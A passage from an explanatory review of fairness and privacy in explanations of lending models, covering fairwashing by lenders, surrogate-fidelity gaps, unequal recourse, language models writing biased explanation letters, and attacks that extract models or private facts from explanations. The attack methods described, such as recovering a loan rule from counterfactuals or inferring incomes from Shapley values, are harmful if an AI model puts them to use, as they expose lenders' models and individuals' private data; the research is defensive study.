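So the argument supports a narrower conclusion, that a flattering explanation chosen by the lender is poor evidence that the decision was fair. A damaging explanation, such as a bank's admission that it would have approved a woman's application had she been a man, is much better evidence of unfairness, because the lender had no reason to choose it.

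The first step also has exceptions. Bordt and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are useful when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers look for faults in their own model. A lender and an applicant may both want advice that leads to a sound loan later, but the lender is unlikely to want the applicant to have evidence for a complaint.

### If the method is fixed, or an auditor has the model

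A regulator could weaken the fourth step by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference group. The lender could then no longer choose an explanation for each applicant, but it would still choose the model. The four equivalent loan formulas give neighbourhood income very different attributions, so a lender that knew the rule could adopt whichever formula looked best under it. Lenders would have similar freedom with real models. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed.

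Bordt and colleagues advise an auditor who can query the model to ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. In the loan example, comparing approval rates shows that the lender approves half the applicants from the poorer neighbourhood and all of those from the richer one. Changing only the neighbourhood field never changes a score, so that field is not the direct cause of the disparity.

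An auditor who also has the code and training data can retrain the model and check that the lender ran its explanation method properly. Bordt and colleagues call explanations useless once an auditor can query the model. That seems right for explanations the lender supplies, but an auditor facing hundreds of features may still want to run an attribution method to decide which ones to examine.

Direct testing also assumes that the lender answers the auditor's queries truthfully. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests a method that looks for inconsistencies to detect whether a company has manipulated the results of an audit. On the Adult data, the manipulation was just strong enough to bring the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes to 80% of the other group's. The method had a 57%, 70% or 80% chance of detecting it, depending on the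 kind of manipulation, so an auditor relying on it would miss a substantial share of dishonest companies.

### Detecting a misleading surrogate

Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, consider a group of applicants who suspect bias and give an auditor their records and decisions. The auditor then requires the company to supply a surrogate that explains those decisions. They measure fairwashing as

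Understatement = approval gap in the model − approval gap in the surrogate

where the approval gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates. Suppose a lender's model approves 70 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B, a gap of 20 points. The two surrogates below agree with the model equally often.

| | Honest surrogate | Misleading surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 90% | 90% |
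| Approved in A | 66 | 60 |
| Approved in B | 50 | 60 |
| Approval gap | 16 points | 0 |
| Model's approvals it reproduces (A, B) | 90%, 90% | 86%, 100% |
| Model's refusals it turns into approvals (A, B) | 10%, 10% | 0%, 20% |

A surrogate can therefore have a high rate of agreement with the model and still be misleading. Error rates for each group are more informative, because the misleading surrogate errs against group A and in favour of group B.

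Even the honest surrogate understates the gap by four points. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that if the error rates are the same in both groups,

Understatement = model's gap × (1 + share of refusals reversed − share of approvals reproduced)

which here is 20 × (1 + 0.1 − 0.9) = 4. They conclude that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the model itself has a gap. This is broader than what they prove, since a surrogate that matches the model perfectly understates nothing, and one whose errors happen to differ between groups could show the full 20 points. Their definition also counts the honest surrogate's four points as fairwashing, although they distinguish such accidents from deliberate cases.

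Their detector, FRAUD-Detect, compares the error rates in the two groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It raises an alarm when the divergence passes a threshold. They tested it with four types of complex model and two types of surrogate on COMPAS, Adult and a bank marketing dataset. When decision trees explaining a random forest on COMPAS showed half the original gap, the divergence was four times as high.

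A company that knows about the detector can try to stay below its threshold. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 21.4 points, a surrogate could show no gap and still pass at a threshold of 0.2. At 0.1, the fairest-looking surrogate that passed had a gap of 10.7 points, so the company could still hide half the disparity. If the threshold were set too low, the detector would flag honest companies.

FRAUD-Detect cannot establish intent, and it checks surrogate models for a whole group of decisions, not the reasons in one applicant's letter. It also needs each person's group and actual decision, and those data are enough to calculate the 20-point gap directly for the people who complained. FRAUD-Detect adds evidence that the company's explanation is misleading.

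Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a misleading surrogate can also rationalise later decisions about people outside the group it was built for, and can carry over to other models. They therefore expect detection to be difficult in practice. They propose measuring the risk beforehand by finding how widely the apparent unfairness varies among surrogates that all imitate the model well. If the range is wide, the company has plenty of room to choose a surrogate that makes the model look fair.

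### Combining methods and proving the calculation

Chauhan and colleagues tried to make attributions harder to manipulate by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, a combination they call SHLIME. They tested it on COMPAS against misleading models of varying quality, measured by the F1 score of one component (where 1 is perfect). SHAP began to fail at a score of about 0.5 and got gradually worse, while LIME worked until about 0.75 and then failed quickly. SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until about the same score as LIME and then declined more slowly, so a good enough misleading model still succeeded.

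The misleading models were built to deceive LIME or SHAP separately, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test needs a model built to deceive the combination. They also leave open how well SHLIME explains models that were not built to deceive, and the loan example suggests a problem. LIME's weights are +2 for income and −1 for utilisation, and the Shapley values are −20 and −15. Their products, −40 and +15, have opposite signs although both features put our applicant below the average. Chauhan and colleagues justify multiplying by saying that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but the Shapley values in this example do not.

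Cryptography can deal with a different risk, that the lender uses one model for the decision and another for the explanation. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, propose this procedure:

1. Before receiving any applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a string that binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It also commits to the settings of the explanation method or makes them public.
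2. For each applicant, it returns the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the lender computed the explanation correctly from the committed model, and reveals nothing else about the weights.
3. The applicant's software checks the proof.

The lender and the applicant each supply a random number used to generate LIME's altered copies, so the lender can't keep redrawing them until it likes the result.

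On Adult, German Credit and a dataset of credit-card customers, a proof for a small neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. Another version first searches for a nearby record with the opposite decision and explains the model there, which could avoid the list of zeros that LIME can produce for our applicant. Each proof for this version took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for ordinary LIME. The networks had only two layers of 16 units and the random forests five or six trees, so the times may differ for a large lender's model.

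Such a proof guarantees that the explanation was calculated correctly, but not that the model is fair. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations, and every proof would still be valid. The lender could also choose flattering settings before committing to them.

A proof of training closes part of this gap. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents one for XGBoost. The proof shows that the lender has a dataset from which the specified training procedure produces the committed model, again without revealing the dataset or the model. It would expose a lender that had secretly altered the procedure, but it does not show that the records are accurate or free of past discrimination.

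### Attributions as evidence of unequal treatment

Attributions might help uncover discrimination if an auditor, rather than the lender, runs the method, but opinions on this differ widely. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes from its review that explainability strongly supports fairness. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness, but that many critics find explanation methods inadequate for detecting bias. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), post hoc methods that can only query a model cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

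Finding the source of a known disparity is a more modest task than certifying fairness. In the loan example, income's interventional value is −20 for everyone from the poorer neighbourhood and +20 for everyone from the richer one, while utilisation's value averages zero in both. The whole 40-point gap between the neighbourhoods therefore comes through income, a fact that comparing average scores alone would not reveal.

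Mougan and colleagues turn this idea into a test, the Equal Treatment Inspector. The auditor calculates Shapley values for many people and trains a second model to predict each person's protected group from those values, excluding the one for the protected group. If the second model does better than chance on new cases, the test reports unequal treatment. The features the second model relies on indicate where the difference arises.

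The test can detect differences that cancel out in the final score. Suppose everyone in group A has an income of 40 and a utilisation of 25, everyone in group B has an income of 55 and a utilisation of 55, and everyone scores 655. With the same averages as before, the Shapley values for income and utilisation are −20 and +15 in group A and +10 and −15 in group B, so the Inspector can always identify the group.

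Mougan and colleagues also tried the Inspector on simulated data in which one feature was related to the protected group but irrelevant to the outcome the model was trained to predict. The Inspector correctly stayed near chance, while a similar test on the raw features raised a false alarm. On US census data about income, the Inspector distinguished racial groups better than a test that used only the model's predictions, and education was a major source of the difference. Nobody knows how much discrimination the census model contains, so this result shows that the Inspector is more sensitive but can't establish that it is more accurate.

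Ferrara (2026) writes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a result better than chance proves that the model treats groups differently. This claim is too strong, as the example with the 655 scores shows. The lender applies one formula to everybody and gives everybody the same score, and the attributions differ only because the groups have different incomes and card use. For a linear formula, the Inspector in effect tests whether the features the model uses differ between groups.

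Such a difference can point to a proxy worth investigating, but it does not show that the lender treated anyone differently because of their group. That distinction has mattered more in US credit law since the 2026 change to Regulation B on disparate impact.

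## Unequal explanations and unequal recourse between groups

A lender that conceals nothing can still give some groups less accurate explanations of its decisions, or leave refused applicants from some groups further from approval. Fair decisions, equally accurate explanations and equal effort to reverse a refusal are separate goals, so a lender can achieve one without the others.

Suppose the lender in the loan example refuses two of ten applicants in each of two groups, A and B. The refused applicants score 640 and 645 in group A, and 610 and 615 in group B. The refusal rates are equal, and if the lender shows everyone the formula, the explanations are perfectly accurate for both groups. But the cut-off is 650, so the average shortfall is 7.5 points in group A and 37.5 in group B. To make up the average shortfall through income alone, a refused applicant would need another $3,750 a year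 in group A and another $18,750 in group B.

Refusal rates can also be very unequal when the shortfalls are equal, as they would be if the lender refused one person in group A and eight in group B, all with scores of 640. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, therefore treat recourse separately from the usual measures of fairness, which concern the decision itself and not what people can do afterwards.

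### The fidelity gap

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure whether explanations are equally accurate for each group. They define fidelity as how closely an explanation's own predictions match those of the model it explains. In the simplest version, it is the share of people for whom the two give the same decision. They then calculate two gaps:

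Gap from average = overall fidelity − fidelity for the worst-served group

Gap between groups = average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups

If a surrogate matches the lender's decisions for 95% of group A and 85% of group B, and the groups are the same size, the two rates differ by 10 points, and each is 5 points from the overall average of 90%.

The table shows the gap between groups for LIME, in percentage points. The last column uses AUC instead of matching decisions. AUC here measures how well LIME's ranking of people agrees with the model's decisions.

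| Dataset | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network | Neural network, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Law students (passing the bar exam) | Race, five groups | 1.5 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Intensive-care patients (death) | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Criminal defendants (reoffending) | Race, two groups | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The result on the Adult dataset depends heavily on the measure. LIME ranked people almost equally well for both sexes, but its predictions fell on the wrong side of the threshold much more often for one sex than the other.

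SHAP had no gap between groups when it used every feature, because SHAP values always add up to the model's output and so match it for everybody. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, as a lender would in a letter.

Explanations of a fair model could still be more faithful for one group than another. One logistic regression predicted death at rates about one percentage point apart for male and female patients, but a small decision tree that imitated it had an AUC gap of 8.1 points between the sexes. For the law students, Balagopalan and colleagues retrained a neural network to make its predictions more equal across races. Retraining reduced the gap in how often an imitating tree matched the network's decisions from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the AUC gap was 5.8 points before and 7.0 after.

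Equal fidelity doesn't guarantee that a surrogate represents the decisions accurately either. The misleading surrogate in the previous section had a fidelity gap of zero but hid a 20-point difference in approval rates. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the amount hidden equals the difference between the groups' average errors, counting errors in opposite directions as cancelling out. That surrogate approved ten too few people in group A and ten too many in group B, which accounts for all 20 points.

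### A different measure of explanation quality

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) test whether an explanation includes the features that matter to the model's output. They hold its five top-ranked features fixed, add small random changes to the rest, and measure how much the output changes. A large change means that something important is missing from the top five.

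One study compared explanations between the sexes on German Credit and a dataset about school students, and between racial groups on COMPAS, using six explanation methods and two types of model. The groups differed significantly in 11 of the 36 combinations, seven of which involved neural networks. SHAP was among the worst methods, with a significant difference in three of its six combinations. This is compatible with its perfect result in the other study, because its numbers can add up to the right total for everyone and still rank the features less reliably for one group.

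Dai and colleagues also compared how stable explanations were, how consistent they were when repeated, and how many features they used. Of 162 tests, 30 found a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about eight at the 5% level, so some of the disparities are probably real, but a significance test doesn't show whether they are large enough to affect anyone. Not every difference is a fault, since explanations for one group may list more features because the model uses more of them for that group.

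### Whether the data, the model or the explainer is responsible

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for the causes of LIME's fidelity gap. They simulated data on 20,000 people in two groups and varied one property at a time. These are the largest gaps in matching decisions that they found:

| Property varied | Largest gap (percentage points) |
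|---|---|
| The disadvantaged group's share of the training data | 1.6 |
| How much of that group's range of feature values is missing from the training data | 4.5 |
| How differently a feature relates to the outcome in the two groups | 27.6 |
| The importance of a feature left out of the model | 1.6 |

Collecting more records from the disadvantaged group did little to narrow the gap. For a neural network that did not use group membership, the gap was 0.19 points whether that group made up 5% or 50% of the training data.

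The 27.6-point gap also came from a neural network without access to group membership. With access, the gap was 5.9 points. For logistic regression, the gap was below 0.6 points with or without access, although a linear model could not represent the difference between the groups. LIME can easily imitate a linear model, and fidelity measures how closely the explanation matches the model, not whether the model is accurate. A lender could therefore reduce its fidelity gap by using a model that is wrong about one group but easy to explain.

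Some of these patterns reversed on the Adult data. Leaving sex out of the neural network reduced the gap from 7.8 to 6.7 points, and leaving out nationality reduced it from 8.3 to 7.0, whereas comparable omissions had increased it in the simulations. The simulations show what can cause a gap but don't identify the cause in a particular dataset. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Mhasawade and colleagues found 7 to 8 points on Adult, while Balagopalan and colleagues had found 20.6, also with LIME and a neural network. Differences in the networks and in LIME's settings could explain the discrepancy.

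Changing the explainer helps somewhat. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted LIME's linear model twice, giving extra weight the second time to the altered copies the first fit got wrong. This reduced but did not eliminate the AUC gap for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Training a surrogate tree on equal numbers of cases from each group mostly did not help.

They also simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on explanations and found that a larger fidelity gap made the officer's decisions more accurate for one sex than for the other. But they took the officer's reactions from studies of a different task, so the simulation doesn't show how real officers would behave.

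### Explanations written by language models

A lender might give SHAP values to a language model and have it write the letter explaining the decision. This adds another stage at which groups can be treated differently. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) studied this stage with five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The study used 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, which were German Credit and three others covering employees in Saudi Arabia, school students in Portugal and law students in the US.

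Each model explained each case with the person's protected characteristics stated, with them withheld, and with one of them swapped for another value. If the swap changes the explanation, the characteristic itself is responsible. If explanations still differ between groups when the characteristics are withheld, the differences must come from other facts about the people.

Factual errors came mainly from the other facts about each person. On German Credit, GPT-4o mini tended to name the applicant's checking account as the main factor, regardless of the SHAP values. The account was actually the main factor for 57% of the men but only 38% of the women, so the model named the main factor correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women.

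The same model treated little work experience as a disadvantage. In the Saudi data, one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini's explanations stated the opposite in 37 of 39 cases. Younger employees were more likely than older ones to have this much experience, and the model gave the correct direction of the most important feature for only 34% of them, compared with 67% of older employees. Relabelling the younger employees as older hardly changed the 34% figure, which fell to 32%.

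The protected characteristic accounted for most of the omissions and differences in tone. Of the explanations Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for non-white law school applicants, 38% included a statement that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision, compared with only 12% of those for white applicants. Labelling the same non-white applicants as white reduced the figure to 10%. The statement is true, but it uses up some of the explanation's 250-word limit. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important features when race was stated and 28.0% when it was withheld.

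For the Portuguese students, GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls, with average scores of 0.37 and 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. Labelling the girls as boys lowered their average score to 0.36. The scores are based on positive and negative words from a list designed for product reviews, so readers may not notice a difference this small.

Withholding protected characteristics removed most of the differences in content and tone but not the factual errors. GPT-4o mini even got more of the Saudi women's details wrong, stating 84.2% correctly instead of 95.6%. The two most expensive models showed no significant group differences in accuracy, and no significant differences of any kind once the characteristics were withheld. With 100 people per dataset and one explanation per person in each condition, Van den Bulck and colleagues could have missed smaller differences.

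### Average distance from approval

Gupta and colleagues measure a person's recourse as the distance to the nearest record the model would approve. They average this over each group's refused members and take the difference:

Recourse gap = | average distance in group A − average distance in group B |

For the loan formula, distance is proportional to the shortfall in points, so the gap in the example above is equivalent to 37.5 − 7.5 = 30 points.

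Because the average shortfall covers only refused people, it can rise when a group's outcomes improve and fall when they worsen. Suppose the group B applicant with 615 corrects an error in their file and gets the loan. The average shortfall among the remaining refused members of group B rises to 40, so the gap widens to 32.5 even though no one is worse off. If the lender instead changed its formula so that two group B applicants who had just qualified now scored 648, the group's average shortfall would fall to 19.75 and the gap would shrink to 12.25, because the lender had refused more people. An auditor should therefore report the gap together with the refusal rates.

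An average can also hide a disadvantaged subgroup. Suppose equal numbers of younger and older people are among those refused in each group:

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 10 points short | 40 points short | 25 |
| Older | 40 points short | 10 points short | 25 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Comparing group A with group B, or younger people with older people, shows no difference in recourse. Auditing each combination of group and age shows that a $5,000 raise would change the decision only for younger people in group A and older people in group B. Such audits need many records because each combination contains fewer people, which is why Balagopalan and colleagues left combinations out of their study of explanations.

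### Effort instead of distance

Distance is a poor measure of effort when one change causes others. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) compares groups using causal recourse, which predicts the consequences of an action. Suppose every refused person has the same record as our applicant. In group A, people use part of any raise to pay off their cards, so a $5,000 raise is enough, as in the earlier example of causal recourse. In group B, people use it to support relatives, so their utilisation stays the same and they need a $12,500 raise. The recourse gap is zero if we measure distance and $7,500 if we measure the raise required.

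A group version of causal fairness takes the easiest action that would reverse each refusal and compares the average effort required in each group. An individual version compares the effort a person needs with the effort the same person would have needed as a member of the other group, allowing for everything that membership would have changed in their life.

Recourse can be equal on average between groups without being equal for individuals, and vice versa. Suppose each group has two refused people, one who needs a $2,000 raise and one who needs a $10,000 raise. The averages are equal, but if each person would have needed the other amount as a member of the other group, all four are treated unfairly under the individual definition. Conversely, group membership might not change the raise anyone needs, but the averages could still differ because one group has more people who need large raises.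 The individual definition also requires more knowledge, because nobody can observe the life a person would have had in another group.

### What equalising recourse costs

Gupta and colleagues changed model training to shrink the recourse gap between groups. For models they could only query, they used LIME to estimate people's distances from the decision boundary, then retrained the model with less weight on refused people who were far from it. This tends to move the boundary towards those people.

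They tested their methods on German Credit and COMPAS (comparing men with women), a credit card dataset (comparing married people with others) and Give Me Credit (comparing people under 35 with others). For random forests, logistic regression and AdaBoost, which combines many simple models, the gap on new cases fell by 14% to 100%. Accuracy usually fell by two percentage points or less, but by about seven in the worst cases, on COMPAS and Give Me Credit. A separate method for support vector machines reduced accuracy by at most about one point, but its benefits didn't always carry over to new cases. With a linear model on German Credit, the gap shrank by 80% in the training data but not at all on new cases. All these tests treated every feature as equally hard to change, so they don't show that real effort became more equal.

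A lender can also close the gap by making approval harder to reach for the group that is closer to it. If it took 30 points from each of the two refused members of group A, their scores would be 610 and 615, the same as in group B. This would reduce the gap to zero without changing any decision or lowering accuracy, but nobody would be better off. Gupta and colleagues designed their retraining to leave the nearer group's distances mostly unchanged, but their definition of equal recourse doesn't require this.

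It would be better to reduce the larger of the two average shortfalls without increasing refusals in either group. Balagopalan and colleagues similarly suggest choosing the explanation method that is most faithful for the worst-served group. Giving group A more demanding advice while keeping the same model would achieve nothing, because people could still take the easier route, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

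Equalising recourse can also make advice less stable. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulates the method for support vector machines over time. In one run, people at first had to raise one feature to gain approval, but 15 steps later they had to lower both features. Anyone who had followed the early advice would then have had to reverse that change.

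Whether equal recourse must reduce accuracy depends on why group B scores lower. If its members with 615 repay as often as group A's members with 645, the formula underrates them by 30 points, and correcting it would make both the shortfalls and the predictions fairer. Gupta and colleagues reject the related complaint that equalising recourse "lowers the bar", because the original bar may have been wrong. The lender can't easily check whether the formula underrates the people it refuses.

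If the formula is equally accurate for both groups, the difference comes from their circumstances, and moving the boundary would approve people who are more likely to default. It wouldn't make a raise easier to get or let people in group B keep more of one after supporting their relatives. Higher pay, affordable care for relatives or help with existing debts could reduce the effort needed to qualify and improve the chance of repayment. A lender can't provide most of these remedies, so a persistent gap in recourse can be a reason for public action even when the lender's model is accurate.

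## What released explanations reveal about models and data

When a lender explains a refusal accurately, it also discloses something about its model, and sometimes about its other customers. This creates four separate risks:

| Risk | What someone could learn | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | How to copy the lender's model | Explanations of enough applications, sometimes only one or two |
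| Membership inference | Whether a person's record helped to train the model, and so whether they were a past customer | That person's record and an explanation of the decision on it |
| Feature inference | Private facts about a person who received an explanation | That person's explanation, and usually some access to the model |
| Linkage | Private facts about a real person whose record the lender shows as an example | A few facts that identify that person |

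Extraction harms the lender, while the other three risks harm individuals, who may not have asked for an explanation. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of the first three risks and conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. They also warn that an attack's success with explanations proves little about whether the explanations helped until someone has tried the same attack without them.

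### How two counterfactuals reveal the loan rule

Suppose the lender tells our applicant that an income of $52,500 or a utilisation of 30% would have been just enough. The records (52.5, 55) and (40, 30) then lie on the decision boundary. Between them, income falls by 12.5 and utilisation by 25. Anyone who knows that the boundary is a straight line can therefore work out that it is

Utilisation = 2 × income − 50

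Our refused applicant is above this line, so the lender refuses people above it and approves everyone else. This is the lender's whole approval rule, but it doesn't determine the scoring formula. For example, a score of 300 + income − 0.5 × utilisation with a cut-off of 325 would produce the same decisions.

Determining the decision boundary of a linear model with d features generally takes d points on that boundary, so a model with 20 features needs 20. One letter to an applicant could supply them all if it gave, for each feature, the smallest change that would be sufficient on its own. If the applicant's score is 25 points below the threshold, a sufficient change of 12.5 in income gives a weight of 2 (25 ÷ 12.5), and a sufficient change of 25 in utilisation gives a weight of 1 (25 ÷ 25). Someone who didn't know the shortfall could still work out the ratio of the weights.

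Even one counterfactual can be enough to work out the ratio of the weights. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) uses the fact that the straight line from an applicant to the closest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle. Our applicant's closest counterfactual, (48, 46), changes income by 0.8 units of $10,000 and utilisation by 0.6 units of 15 points. Per $1,000 of income and per point of utilisation, the weights are therefore in the ratio 0.08 to 0.04, or 2 to 1. This calculation requires knowing how the lender measures distance.

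Curved boundaries need more points because each closest counterfactual reveals only the direction of the boundary at one place. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that for a smooth boundary around a convex approval region (one with no dents), the copy's expected error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2 / (d − 1))

where n is the number of counterfactuals. With three features, halving the error takes about twice as many counterfactuals. With 20 features, it takes about 700 times as many. This result is for large n and counts errors over every possible record, including many that no real applicant would have.

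### Copying more complex models

In practice, a useful copy may need far fewer queries than this suggests. Dissanayake and Dutta trained neural networks on four datasets and tried to copy them using 400 queries, receiving counterfactuals only for refused cases. If the copy is trained to treat a counterfactual as an ordinary approved case, its boundary tends to move too far towards the refusals. They avoided this by training the copy in a way that accounts for counterfactuals lying close to the boundary. The table shows how often the copies' decisions matched the originals' on test records.

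| Dataset | Counterfactuals treated as ordinary cases | Counterfactuals treated as close to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91% | 94% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% |
| Credit card default | 89% | 99% |
| HELOC | 91% | 96% |

These copies had the same structure as the original, but copies with a different structure did almost as well. Agreement with the original also depended on the type of counterfactual. On HELOC, with another network and 200 queries, agreement was 96% with the closest counterfactuals but 82% with the plausible ones from CCHVAE, which often go well past the decision boundary. It was also 96% when the counterfactual was the nearest real approved record, so requiring realistic counterfactuals doesn't reliably protect the model from being copied.

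Oksuz and colleagues describe a 2025 attack by Khouna and colleagues that recovers decision trees and random forests exactly from suitable counterfactuals. A 2026 attack by Otto and colleagues recovers linear classifiers exactly with a few targeted queries. Both attacks assume that the service returns very precise counterfactuals.

Gradients can reveal even more than counterfactuals. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that one gradient reveals all the weights of any linear model, such as the loan formula's +2 and −1. For a simple classifier of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they needed one gradient query instead of 784 ordinary predictions. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the number of gradient queries needed to copy a two-layer network depends on the size of its hidden layer but not on the number of features.

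In experiments with images, a copy of a larger digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 prediction queries. For two large networks that classified photographs, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered inputs, gave almost no protection against copying.

Milli and colleagues studied a hypothetical service that returns gradients on request. A lender's model is much harder to copy if the lender sends one letter per application, because 400 queries would require 400 applications. An online tool that lets people try different figures is closer to the hypothetical service, and applicants could also pool their letters.

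### Whether a person was in the training data

Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so a model's predictions are often more certain for people in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used this to guess who was in that data. Their attacker has a set of records, half from the training data, and obtains the model's gradient for each. If a record's gradient values vary little across its features, the attacker guesses that the person was in the training data.

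The attack worked on a dataset of shopping histories with 600 features and a dataset of Texas hospital stays with 6,170. It did no better than guessing on Adult and a set of diabetic patients' records. The models that leaked had memorised much of their training data. The Texas model classified 98% of its training cases correctly but only 52% of new ones, while the Adult model classified 85% of both correctly. Attacks using LIME also failed, though Shokri and colleagues tested them on a smaller scale. An attacker who already knew the correct answer for each record, such as whether the person repaid, seemed to gain nothing from the explanations.

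Counterfactuals can leak membership in a similar way. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) describes an attacker who has someone's record and a single counterfactual for it. A large distance between the two suggests that the person was in the training data. In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker first trains other models on similar data to learn what distance to expect for people outside the training data.

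Oksuz and colleagues report one of the stronger results, for the HELOC dataset with counterfactuals from CCHVAE. The attack had an AUC of 0.679, where 0.5 is guessing, and identified 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At those rates, it would flag about 51 of 1,000 past customers in the training data and 10 of 1,000 outsiders. With 100,000 outsiders, it would wrongly flag 1,000, and about 95% of the people flagged would be outsiders. Several tests on Adult and a diabetes dataset gave results close to guessing.

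More recent attacks need less access or learn more from the access they have. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and Lautraite (2026) infer membership from a set of counterfactuals alone, without querying the model. In a 2026 study of brain-activity recordings, which Oksuz and colleagues include, Ezzeddine and colleagues found that adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

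Explanations by influential training cases show training records directly, so the attacker doesn't have to guess. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the whole training set by choosing their queries carefully when the data had many features. Unusual records tend to be more influential, so members of minorities were at greater risk of exposure. In Koh and Liang's hospital model, for example, a query about one child could reveal the records of all four children in the training data.

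### Working out private facts from an attribution

A refusal letter can also reveal facts about the person who receives it. Suppose someone finds our applicant's Shapley values, −20 for income and −15 for utilisation, but not the rest of the file. Each value is the feature's weight times the applicant's difference from the average. The finder can learn the weights and averages by submitting two records of their own and comparing the explanations, then calculate that the applicant's income is 50 − 20 ÷ 2 = 40 and their utilisation is 40 + 15 = 55.

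Oksuz and colleagues credit Toma and Kikuchi with showing that this recovery is exact for linear regression with exact Shapley values. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2024) describes an attack on more complex models. The attacker queries the model to learn how features relate to Shapley values, then uses that relationship to infer another person's features from their explanation. Luo, Jiang and Xiao tested the attack on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and the features that mattered most to the model were the easiest to recover. The attack is harder without similar data to learn from, and estimating Shapley values by sampling adds noise.

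These tests used commercial tools, so they are closer to real conditions than most of this research, but the attacker still has to get hold of another person's explanation. That could happen through a data breach, an intercepted letter or a screenshot posted online.

Leaving a sensitive feature out of a model doesn't always keep it private. Duddu and Boutet, also in the survey, inferred race or sex from explanations of models that did not use those features. They could do this because other features were correlated with race or sex, as income is with neighbourhood income in the loan example.

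### Recognising a real person in an example

FACE and nearest-neighbour methods can return a real customer's record as the counterfactual. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) describes work by Goethals and colleagues on explanation linkage attacks, which extract private attributes from such a record. For example, the lender might show our applicant an approved customer who is 61, works as a vet and lives in the same small town. If there is only one such vet, the applicant can identify that person and learn their income and card use from the record, without technical skill or further queries.

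The four kinds of record in the loan example pose little risk because 20 past borrowers share each one. With 20 columns of data, many records would be unique. One remedy is k-anonymity, or releasing only descriptions that fit at least k people. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested this with k = 2 and found that it usually protected sensitive attributes better but made the explanations much less valid. The loan example suggests why. If the lender replaced "an income of $60,000" with "an income of $50,000 to $60,000", an applicant who reached $50,000 with a utilisation of 55 would score only 645.

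### What the defences cost

Query limits make a complex model harder to copy, but they do little to protect a linear model that an attacker can recover from a single letter. An attacker can also get around the limits by spreading queries across several identities. The limits don't prevent linkage, or a membership attack that needs only one counterfactual. They also hinder honest applicants who want to try different figures or look for errors.

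Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what is released. A randomised training method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of possible results R,

P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R)

A smaller ε gives more protection. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone was in the training data, the result can raise that estimate to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, or 73% when ε is 1. Any explanation computed only from the trained model has the same guarantee. A method that also uses customers' records, for example to return the nearest approved record, needs separate protection.

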